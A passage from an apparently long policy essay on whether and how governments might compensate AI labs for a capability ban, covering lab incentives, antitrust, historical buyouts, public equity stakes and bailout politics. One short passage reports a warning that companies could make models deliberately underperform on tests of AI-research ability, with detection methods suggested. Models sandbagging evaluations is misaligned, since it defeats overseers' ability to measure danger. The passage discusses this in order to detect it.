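One lab may be ahead of the other. Suppose racing is worth $50 billion to the leader and $10 billion to the follower, while a ban would give each $35 billion. The leader would lose $15 billion from the ban and the follower would gain $25 billion. If the follower paid the leader $20 billion, the leader would end up with $55 billion and the follower with $15 billion, so both would do better than by racing, and the government would not have to contribute.

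In practice, a follower might not have $20 billion, and lenders might doubt that the ban would last long enough for the follower to repay them. Labs would also disagree about who was ahead, because the leader would collect the payment. If there were several followers, each would want the others to pay.

The figures leave out the public, which would bear most of the harm from a disaster and might gain far more from a ban than either lab. They also depend on labs caring only about profit. A founder who fears a catastrophe might stop for less than $25 billion, while one who wants to be first to build superintelligence might refuse any sum.

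### Reporting or hiding evidence of danger

A lab often learns that its model is dangerous before anyone else does. Suppose a model will earn $40 billion if it stays on sale and nothing if the government bans it. If the lab reports the danger, the government will ban the model. If the lab keeps quiet, there is a 25% chance that somebody else will find out and the model will be banned anyway, so the lab will earn $30 billion on average. A lab in this position has a strong reason to hide what it knows.

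The government could offer the lab $30 billion to report the danger, or combine a smaller payment with a fine for concealing it. If the fine were $60 billion, staying silent would be worth only $15 billion to the lab, so a payment of that size would be enough.

But a lab with an unsuccessful model could exaggerate its dangers to collect $15 billion for something worth much less. Officials would have to confirm the danger before paying, and limiting payments based on past costs would make false reports less profitable.

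Labs can also conceal danger during testing. The AI Futures Project warns that companies might deliberately make their models underperform on tests of AI research ability. It suggests that inspectors could probably detect this by training the models further on the tested tasks and using AI to review the company's research. It also expects companies to press outside risk assessors to judge their systems safe.

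### Holding out for a better price

If the government needs every lab to stop, each lab has an incentive to sign last. Suppose stopping would cost each of three labs $20 billion, and the government will pay up to $100 billion in total if all three agree. Once two have accepted $20 billion each, the third can ask for $60 billion. All three labs know this, so none wants to sign first. Meanwhile, they continue training, and the systems the government wants to stop become more capable.

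One possible remedy is a clause like the one in Alberta's contract with the coal company TransAlta, which entitled the company to any materially better formula that another company received. If the first two labs had the same protection, giving the third $60 billion would raise the total bill to $180 billion. That would exceed the government's limit, so it could convincingly refuse. A law that bound all three labs and fixed the payment would avoid the problem, because the government would not need any lab's consent.

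### Employees who own shares

Employees are often in the best position to report a danger, but many have much of their wealth in their employer's shares. Someone with $5 million in shares would lose $3 million if a ban cut the price by 60%. Stock options can lose an even larger fraction of their value. Using an option to buy shares at $50 gains an employee $50 a share when they trade at $100, but would gain nothing if a ban cut the price to $40.

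Compensating the company would be an expensive way to win over its employees. If employees owned 10% of the shares, about $9 of every $10 paid would benefit other investors. A company could instead pay its safety staff more in cash and less in shares, so that they had less to lose by reporting a danger.

Some employees have spoken out despite owning shares in their companies. In July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). The letter put little of their wealth at risk, however, because it asked for the ability to slow down rather than an immediate slowdown. The signatories were also a small fraction of the four companies' workforce.

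### Competitors outside the agreement

Foreign competition could turn labs against a ban that they would otherwise welcome. If a foreign lab took $10 billion of business from each of the two equal labs after they stopped, each would get $25 billion instead of $35 billion. That is less than the $30 billion each could get by racing.

Economists have studied a similar problem with fossil fuels. When a group of countries cuts its own coal production, the world price rises and other countries mine more. When it cuts consumption instead, the price falls and other countries burn more. *Buy Coal! A Case for Supply-Side Environmental Policy* (Harstad, 2012) reports that most estimates of this "leakage" are between 5% and 25% of the emissions the group avoids. One long-term study estimates up to 130%, which would mean the policy increased total emissions.

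Harstad's solution is for the group to buy foreign coal deposits that are barely worth mining and leave them in the ground. In an example with invented figures, a foreign country has four deposits of one million tonnes each, which cost $20, $30, $52 and $58 a tonne to mine. Coal sells for $50 a tonne, so the country mines only the first two. If the group closes some of its own mines and the price rises to $60, the other two become profitable as well.

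Buying the $20 deposit would cost at least $40 million at the new price, and the other country would still open the other two. The $52 and $58 deposits would earn only $8 million and $2 million, so the group could buy both for a little over $10 million. It could then close its own mines without causing the other country to produce more. In Harstad's model, the group keeps buying deposits as long as the harm from burning the coal exceeds the owner's profit from mining it.

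If a government paid only the leading AI labs to stop, customers who wanted more capable models would turn to the labs just behind them, which would then have more reason to expand. Harstad's approach would restrict domestic labs by law and use public money to buy out foreign labs whose next training run is barely worth its cost to them, since these labs should be relatively cheap to buy out.

But training, unlike a coal deposit, can move. If a lab sold its right to train larger models, its staff could join a new company and start again. Chips are easier to count and control, but if the government bought large numbers of them, manufacturers would make more. Harstad also assumes that countries outside the group care only about the economic value of fuel. A government that considers advanced AI essential to its security would demand far more than a lab's lost profit, or refuse to sell.

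Leakage is also less of a problem for AI than for coal. The AI Futures Project argues that slowing American labs would slow Chinese ones too, because the American models they could imitate and the methods they could steal would be less advanced. This effect could outweigh the extra business that Chinese labs gained, at least until they caught up.

### What labs have offered without payment

Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis have said they would slow down if other countries did, but these statements are weak evidence of what either company would do. A lab that wanted to stop but feared stopping alone would make this offer, and so might a lab that didn't want to stop and expected other countries to refuse.

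In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower progress. It proposed that outside evaluators work inside every frontier lab, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits to the rate of progress, and that governments then seek a global arrangement. Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step immediately. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed the same day and promised evaluators similar access (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). Elon Musk also endorsed the call. A month earlier, OpenAI had said it would slow development of its Astra model because of cybersecurity concerns.

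The leader in the example loses from a ban, but it could gain from a slowdown that kept the labs in their current order. If the slowdown gave the leader 55 and the follower 15, both would do better than by racing, without any payment. This could explain why Amodei proposed slowing development "without sacrificing commercial advantage" when, as Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. It does not show that Amodei was insincere, but it makes his proposal weaker evidence that Anthropic would accept a ban that took away its lead.

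Amodei went further at the end of November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He rejected a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", but wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. He proposed a law that would let the government block dangerous training and make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. Anthropic would meanwhile try a 14-day wait and delay one large training run by six weeks.

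In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project estimates how much these steps would achieve. The project favours a much longer slowdown. By its modelling, a 14-day wait adopted throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. The six-week training delay would hold back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research would continue. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, but these steps look like small sacrifices compared with a capability ban.

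The Trump administration has also privately asked AI labs to pause research on the mathematics behind encryption, a request that became public in December. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the request came after Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the National Security Agency (NSA) and a federal AI testing centre that they were making unexpectedly fast progress in this area. Faisal (2026) adds in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* that the NSA wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinated with it.

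It is unclear whether all the labs complied, and a joint statement by OpenAI and Anthropic on 5 December announced no pause. They had still reported a danger without any known promise of compensation, but cryptography is a small part of their business, so they risked much less than a lab would by reporting a reason to ban its main product. They also depend on the government for contracts and permissions, which gives them a reason to cooperate even without payment.

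None of these episodes appears to have involved payment. The employees asked in their letter for tools to slow development, and Amodei's proposals for slowing it do not include compensation. VandeHei mentions no payment for the cryptography pause or for several AI models that the administration reportedly rejected or pulled back. Amodei also did not ask for protection from lawsuits, which could have substituted for payment. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that new rules should not weaken companies' existing liability for harm.

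These cases show that labs will take modest steps without compensation. No lab has given up its most profitable work for free, so the cases leave open whether one would.

### Antitrust limits on agreements between labs

The labs did ask for permission to coordinate. US antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce, and Amodei acknowledged in September that some forms of coordination would need government support. Within days, a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI of illegally coordinating a slowdown that could harm paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

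Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption from antitrust liability. The administration used "moat-digging" to mean that the companies were trying to protect themselves from competition. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson also doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and an exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

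The exemption could be worth a great deal to the labs. In the first example, a binding agreement to stop would raise their combined profit by $10 billion, and customers would have to wait for better models. Labs that met to discuss safety could also agree on prices.

Antitrust experts surveyed for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) mostly opposed an exemption but thought official guidance would help. One suggestion was a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a planned agreement. One expert doubted that the law lets agencies weigh safety against lost competition, citing National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978). The engineers had forbidden competitive bidding among themselves, arguing that low prices would lead to dangerous work, and the Supreme Court rejected that defence.

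A private payment from the follower to the leader would be especially risky under antitrust law. In FTC v. Actavis (2013), the Supreme Court held that a drug maker can violate antitrust law by paying a potential competitor to delay a cheaper version of its drug. A lab that paid another to stop training could expect a similar challenge, even if its motive was safety.

A ban passed by Congress would avoid most of this difficulty, because labs that obeyed it would be following the law, not a private agreement. Competitors can also generally lobby together for legislation without breaking antitrust law. If Congress wanted the follower to compensate the leader, it could write a levy and a payment into the same statute.

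## Political support and ways to pay

Congress would have to approve any payment that a court had not ordered. Offering money can win over lawmakers who represent those hurt by a law, but it can also drive away voters who think those groups deserve nothing. Four earlier laws show both effects. Three paid the people they hurt, and the fourth paid nothing.

| Law | Payment | Who bore the cost | What followed |
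|---|---|---|---|
| Britain's abolition of slavery, 1833 | £20 million to slave owners, about 40% of a year's government spending | Taxpayers, largely through loans | About 800,000 people became free, most of them after four more years of forced labour |
| End of US tobacco quotas, 2004 | About $10 billion over ten years to quota owners and growers | Tobacco manufacturers and importers | Tobacco farms fell from about 57,000 in 2002 to 16,000 in 2007 |
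| Australia's gun buyback, 1996–97 | About A$300 million to gun owners | Taxpayers, through a one-year rise in an income tax | Owners handed in about 640,000 guns |
| US Prohibition, 1920 | Nothing | Brewers, distillers and bar owners | The ban lasted until 1933 |

### What the four cases can show

Britain's abolition of slavery is the best evidence that payment can get a law passed. Slave owners and their creditors sat in Parliament, and the colonial assemblies had to pass matching laws. The government first offered the planters a loan of £15 million, then changed it to a gift of £20 million when they objected. It withheld each colony's share until the colony passed a satisfactory abolition law, and a similar condition would suit a deal with AI developers. But nobody can know whether Parliament would have passed the law with a smaller payment, since a slave revolt in Jamaica and the reform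 of Parliament in 1832 had already weakened the planters.

People who object morally to compensating those who cause harm usually cite the same payment to slave owners, which gave the freed people nothing. American abolitionists argued in 1833 that if anyone deserved compensation, it was the enslaved. AI developers have done nothing comparable, since their work was lawful and most of the feared harm has not happened. Still, a law that paid developers to stop endangering the public but paid nothing to people their systems had already hurt would invite a similar complaint. The best reply is that if payment brings forward a law that prevents great harm, refusing to pay on principle leaves the potential victims worse off.

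The tobacco buyout was politically easier because Congress charged manufacturers instead of taxpayers. The manufacturers gained from cheaper leaf and could pass some of the cost on to smokers. The buyout is a poor parallel in one respect, because it ended a price-support scheme from the 1930s and did not ban anything. The Senate had voted to combine it with federal regulation of tobacco products, but negotiators from the two houses kept the money and dropped the regulation, which Congress did not pass until 2009. Supporters of an AI ban who offered payment to win votes could likewise end up with the payment and no ban.

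Australia bought back newly banned guns after a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in April 1996. Its constitution requires "just terms" when the federal government acquires property, but the states passed the bans and that clause does not bind them, so it is debatable how far the clause compelled the payment. The public already supported the bans overwhelmingly. The money mattered more for compliance, because the police did not know who owned many of the guns. A government already knows who the frontier AI developers are. Chips are more like guns, since they have many owners and some could be hidden in unmarked buildings, so a buyback would suit chips better than models.

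Prohibition shows that a country can close a large industry without compensating it. Brewers could not stop the campaign against alcohol, which won two-thirds of each house of Congress and three-quarters of the states. Repeal came mainly because of crime, evasion and the need for tax revenue in the Depression, not because of the lack of compensation. But some brewers had kept their plants running by making malt syrup and near-beer, and they were selling real beer on the day it became legal again in April 1933. An AI developer that received no compensation and kept its chips, staff and model weights could return just as quickly, and it would have a strong reason to lobby for repeal.

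Payment therefore seems most useful when the losers can block a law or hide what it forbids. Countries with large coal industries have usually paid for the same reason. Frontier developers have money for lobbying and lawsuits, but they employ few voters. They also have no equivalent of the tobacco states, whose senators from both parties wanted the buyout.

### Proposals to take a share of AI companies

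The best-known proposals in the United States would move value in the opposite direction, from AI companies to the public. Senator Bernie Sanders's plan would put half the stock of the largest ones into a sovereign wealth fund. A seven-member commission would vote the shares, and the president would choose its members from a list supplied by Congress. Paying out 5% of the fund each year would give everyone in America more than $1,000, according to his Senate office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*.

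The same announcement promises that if the companies lose value, they will bear the losses and the government will not. That is true only in that the public would have paid nothing for the shares. A fund that owns half the stock bears half of any loss. If a capability ban cut the companies' value by 40%, the annual payment would drop from about $1,000 to about $600, and every household would have a reason to oppose the ban. But compensating shareholders would cost the government half as much, because half the money would go to its own fund.

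OpenAI has suggested a much smaller transfer. According to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*, the company may give the government 5% of its shares and hopes that other labs will do the same. The stake would be worth $42.6 billion at OpenAI's March 2026 valuation. The talks were at a very early stage, and the deal would probably need an act of Congress. Investors told Axios that the idea looked like a publicity stunt.

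Even a donated stake would give the government a financial interest in whether OpenAI may release a model. *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (Schneier on Security, 2026) raises this objection to Sanders's larger plan, arguing that public ownership would encourage the government to remove regulations and promote AI regardless of how responsibly companies use it. For anyone who wants a capability ban, this is probably the most serious problem with public stakes.

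Huddleston and DeHaven (2026) object from the other side of politics in *Government Ownership Isn't the Answer to AI Anxiety*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that generally opposes regulation. They too expect a regulator with shares to hesitate before enforcing rules that would lower the shares' price. They add that the government might steer contracts to the companies it owned, or back the wrong companies. They also doubt that a gift of shares is truly voluntary when the recipient controls the company's permits and contracts.

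David Sacks, formerly President Donald Trump's White House AI adviser, blamed AI executives for frightening the public about their own products. He said he could "almost support" the senator's plan as a "stupidity tax" (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'*). But he opposed it, warning of "corporate-government fusion" and of a state that could use AI to rewrite history and watch its citizens.

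Trump said in June 2026 that the government might take stakes in AI companies. Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, calls a public stake in companies that lose billions of dollars a year "a bailout in a blazer". The label fits if the government pays for the shares, but not if the shares are donated, unless the government later feels obliged to rescue a company it partly owns.

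The security writer Bruce Schneier and Nathan E. Sanders (not the senator) would go furthest. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, they propose that the government take over the two companies if investors abandon them. Public bodies such as the national laboratories would continue the research, and the data centres would operate like electricity or water utilities. Executives and investors would get no "golden parachute", and researchers would have to accept civil-service pay or leave.

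Schneier and Sanders assume that the labs' products are too useful to lose, so their argument fits poorly with a ban. A public lab can train a dangerous model as easily as a private one, although they would limit training according to its cost and benefit to the public. If a ban had caused the collapse, the owners would also complain that the government had destroyed the companies' value and then bought them cheaply. The collapse has not happened, and Anthropic's public offering succeeded three months after the essay appeared.

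Under these proposals, AI shareholders would give up 5% of their stock, half of it, or, after a collapse, all of it. A proposal to refund even their unrecovered costs would be very different from those now being debated.

### Bailouts and public opinion

Opposition to rescuing AI companies crosses party lines. On 28 October 2026, two House Democrats, Greg Casar and Maxine Waters, presented a resolution against federal bailouts of AI companies and the financial institutions that invested in them. Under their proposal, failing companies would go through ordinary bankruptcy, while Congress would protect workers, households and retirement savings (Luckey 2026, *Democrats Push to Prevent Taxpayer Bailouts for AI Companies*). Two days later, Bolt (2026) urged Republicans to support the idea as a defence of capitalism in *Democrats Accidentally Made the Case for Capitalism on AI Bailouts*, a commentary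 on the conservative site Townhall.

Casar also sponsors the main American bill to ban superintelligence and has publicly opposed rescuing the companies it would hurt. However, the resolution is not binding and concerns companies that fail because their investments go wrong. It would not prevent Congress from compensating AI companies for a ban.

Many of the opponents have the bank rescue of 2008 in mind. *An AI Bailout Will Be a ‘Which Side Are You On’ Moment* (Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis, 2026) argues that Barack Obama's presidency suffered because voters believed it had saved the bankers and left everyone else to cope alone. Critics now use the word "bailout" broadly. *How Congress’s Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout* (Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer, 2026) applies it to a bill on building permits, and AI Now Institute's *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* applies it to tax credits, federal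 loans and government purchases of AI. These critics would certainly call direct payments to AI developers a bailout too.

Compensation for a ban differs from a bailout because the government causes the loss. That difference would be hard to explain if AI share prices were already falling when the ban passed. An investor in a failing company might welcome a ban that came with a refund, since it would be the only way to get the money back. Measuring losses by market value just before the bill appeared would limit this problem, but refunding past spending would not.

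No published poll appears to have asked Americans whether they would compensate AI companies for a ban. The closest evidence concerns taxing those companies or helping their workers:

- **Taking stock.** 69% supported making AI companies hand half their stock to a public fund, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*. Support fell to 64% when the pollster said that Senator Sanders backed the idea, as InvestmentNews' *Americans back sharing AI wealth as debate over industry’s economic benefits grows* (2026) reports. Even then, 48% of Republicans were in favour, according to the pollster, Verasight (2026).
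- **Workers or companies.** Nearly 60% preferred help for people who lose their jobs to AI over incentives for tech companies, in a poll that Gizmodo describes. The question was somewhat loaded, because it described the incentives as letting companies profit while eliminating American jobs.
- **Taxes for retraining.** 74% of voters supported taxing AI companies to train displaced workers, according to the progressive pollster Data for Progress.

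A much larger survey, CSAIP's *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026), had similar results. It tested 79 economic policies and gave people short arguments for and against each one. Help with jobs and training kept significantly more support than taxes or public ownership. CSAIP campaigns for wider sharing of the gains from AI, but presenting both sides makes its results more convincing than a simple poll's.

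These results suggest that a plan to pay shareholders would start out unpopular. They are not conclusive, because nobody asked people to choose between a ban with compensation and no ban, which might be the actual choice. In October 2026, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast (Ortutay and Sanders 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Some of them might accept paying developers to stop.

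### Paying without writing a cheque

A government worried about the politics could pay in a less visible way, though somebody would still bear the cost.

**Tax write-offs.** A company that abandons an asset can usually deduct the remaining cost from taxable profit. At the American corporate tax rate of 21%, writing off the invented company's $2 billion sunk cost would save it at most $420 million, which other taxpayers would have to make up. It might save much less. Since 2025 companies have been able to deduct the full cost of new equipment immediately, so many will have used the deduction before any ban. A company without profits has no tax to reduce and must wait for profitable years, which a ban might prevent. The government could pay it cash for unused deductions, but the payment would be as visible as any other subsidy.

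**Buying chips and data centres.** In *After the AI Crash*, a Vanderbilt University paper, Ramzanali (2026) proposes that public bodies buy stranded data centres after a market crash and turn them into a "public cloud" offering computing power alongside commercial providers. Federal research centres and states could buy them, perhaps at court-ordered auctions. Taxpayers would pay but would own something useful in return. A ban could also strand data centres, and the public cloud could then run permitted models for scientists.

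Ramzanali wants the government to buy cheaply and warns it not to bid prices up, but an owner seeking compensation wants it to pay more than anyone else would. Suppose a data centre cost $5 billion, $4 billion of it borrowed, and the best private offer after a ban is $1.5 billion. If the government pays slightly more than that, it gets a bargain, but the lenders lose about $2.5 billion and the owner gets nothing. If it pays $4 billion, the lenders recover everything and the owner still gets nothing. The owner would recover its own $1 billion only if the government paid the full $5 billion, more than three times the best private offer.

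**Guaranteed contracts.** The government could promise to buy permitted work, such as AI for medical research or tests of other companies' models. Only the profit on a contract compensates a company, because the rest covers the cost of the work. If contracts earn a profit of 20%, it would take $10 billion of them to make up a $2 billion loss. Taxpayers would pay the full $10 billion, and much of it would be wasted unless the government needed the work anyway. Contracts would also favour established companies over the startups that a ban might hurt most. They may not be popular either. Rainey Center's *Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* found voters deeply sceptical of multi-billion-dollar AI contracts in areas such as policing and immigration.

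A government could fund compensation with a levy on companies that gain from the ban. Britain used a similar levy in 1904, when magistrates were closing pubs to reduce drinking. A fund compensated owners who lost a licence through no fault of their own, and the remaining pubs, which gained customers, paid into it. After an AI ban, the companies that gain might include those whose models fall just below the limit. A levy on them would spare taxpayers, although their customers would probably pay part of it through higher prices. But if a ban affected every large developer and reduced the whole industry's profits, there might be few companies to charge.

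**Support for workers only.** Ramzanali recommends larger and longer unemployment benefits after a crash, as well as public jobs. Congress added $600 a week to unemployment benefits early in the Covid-19 pandemic, though outdated computer systems delayed some payments. If a ban put 100,000 people out of work, paying each of them $1,000 a week for a year would cost $5.2 billion. That is far less than shareholders could lose, and voters seem to like this kind of help. But helping workers would not satisfy a company that could block the law or win a takings case.

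Casar and two other House Democrats have proposed a tax on large AI companies to create jobs for people who lose theirs to AI, according to MLex's *US House Democrats introduce bill to tax AI companies, offset layoffs* (2026). Such a tax would be a poor way to fund support after a ban, because it would raise the least money when the industry was shrinking. A government that wanted to use it would need to build up a reserve before the ban.

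### Who should be paid first

If a court finds a taking, the government must pay the owner of the property, even if Congress would prefer to pay others first. Congress can decide how to divide only the money that it pays voluntarily.

Employees have the best claim on grounds of fairness. Most had little say in what their company built, and losing a salary hurts a family sooner than a fall in share prices hurts a fund. Compensation should replace their wages for a limited time, up to a cap, and should not cover losses on their shares. American bankruptcy law already ranks recent unpaid wages ahead of most other unsecured debts, up to about $17,000 per worker.

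Small suppliers should come next. A firm that built cooling equipment for one cancelled data centre may be unable to sell it to anyone else. It would also have little hope in court, as the company that built transport equipment for the Barnwell nuclear plant discovered, so a payment from Congress might be its only remedy. Nvidia is also a supplier, but it needs help far less because it can sell its chips to other customers.

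Lenders have a weaker claim because they charged interest for the risk of not being repaid. The best argument for helping them is that their losses would spread. Ramzanali points out that much of the "private credit" behind data centres comes from pension funds, life insurers and retirement accounts. Protecting those savers directly, as Casar and Waters suggest, would probably still cost less than repaying every lender, including those who could easily afford the loss.

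Shareholders should be compensated last, because they stood to keep all the profits and many of them bought their shares after the industry's own warnings. But if the purpose is to buy consent, the government would have to pay founders and large shareholders first, however unfair that seemed to the workers, because they decide whether a company fights the law.

A payment to the company could accidentally put lenders ahead of suppliers and staff. Suppose a bankrupt developer has $3 billion in assets. It owes $6 billion to lenders, who have first claim on everything it owns, and $1.1 billion to suppliers and staff. If the government gives the company $2 billion, the lenders collect $5 billion and nobody else receives anything. If the government instead pays the suppliers and staff directly, it can cover everything they are owed and have $900 million left over.
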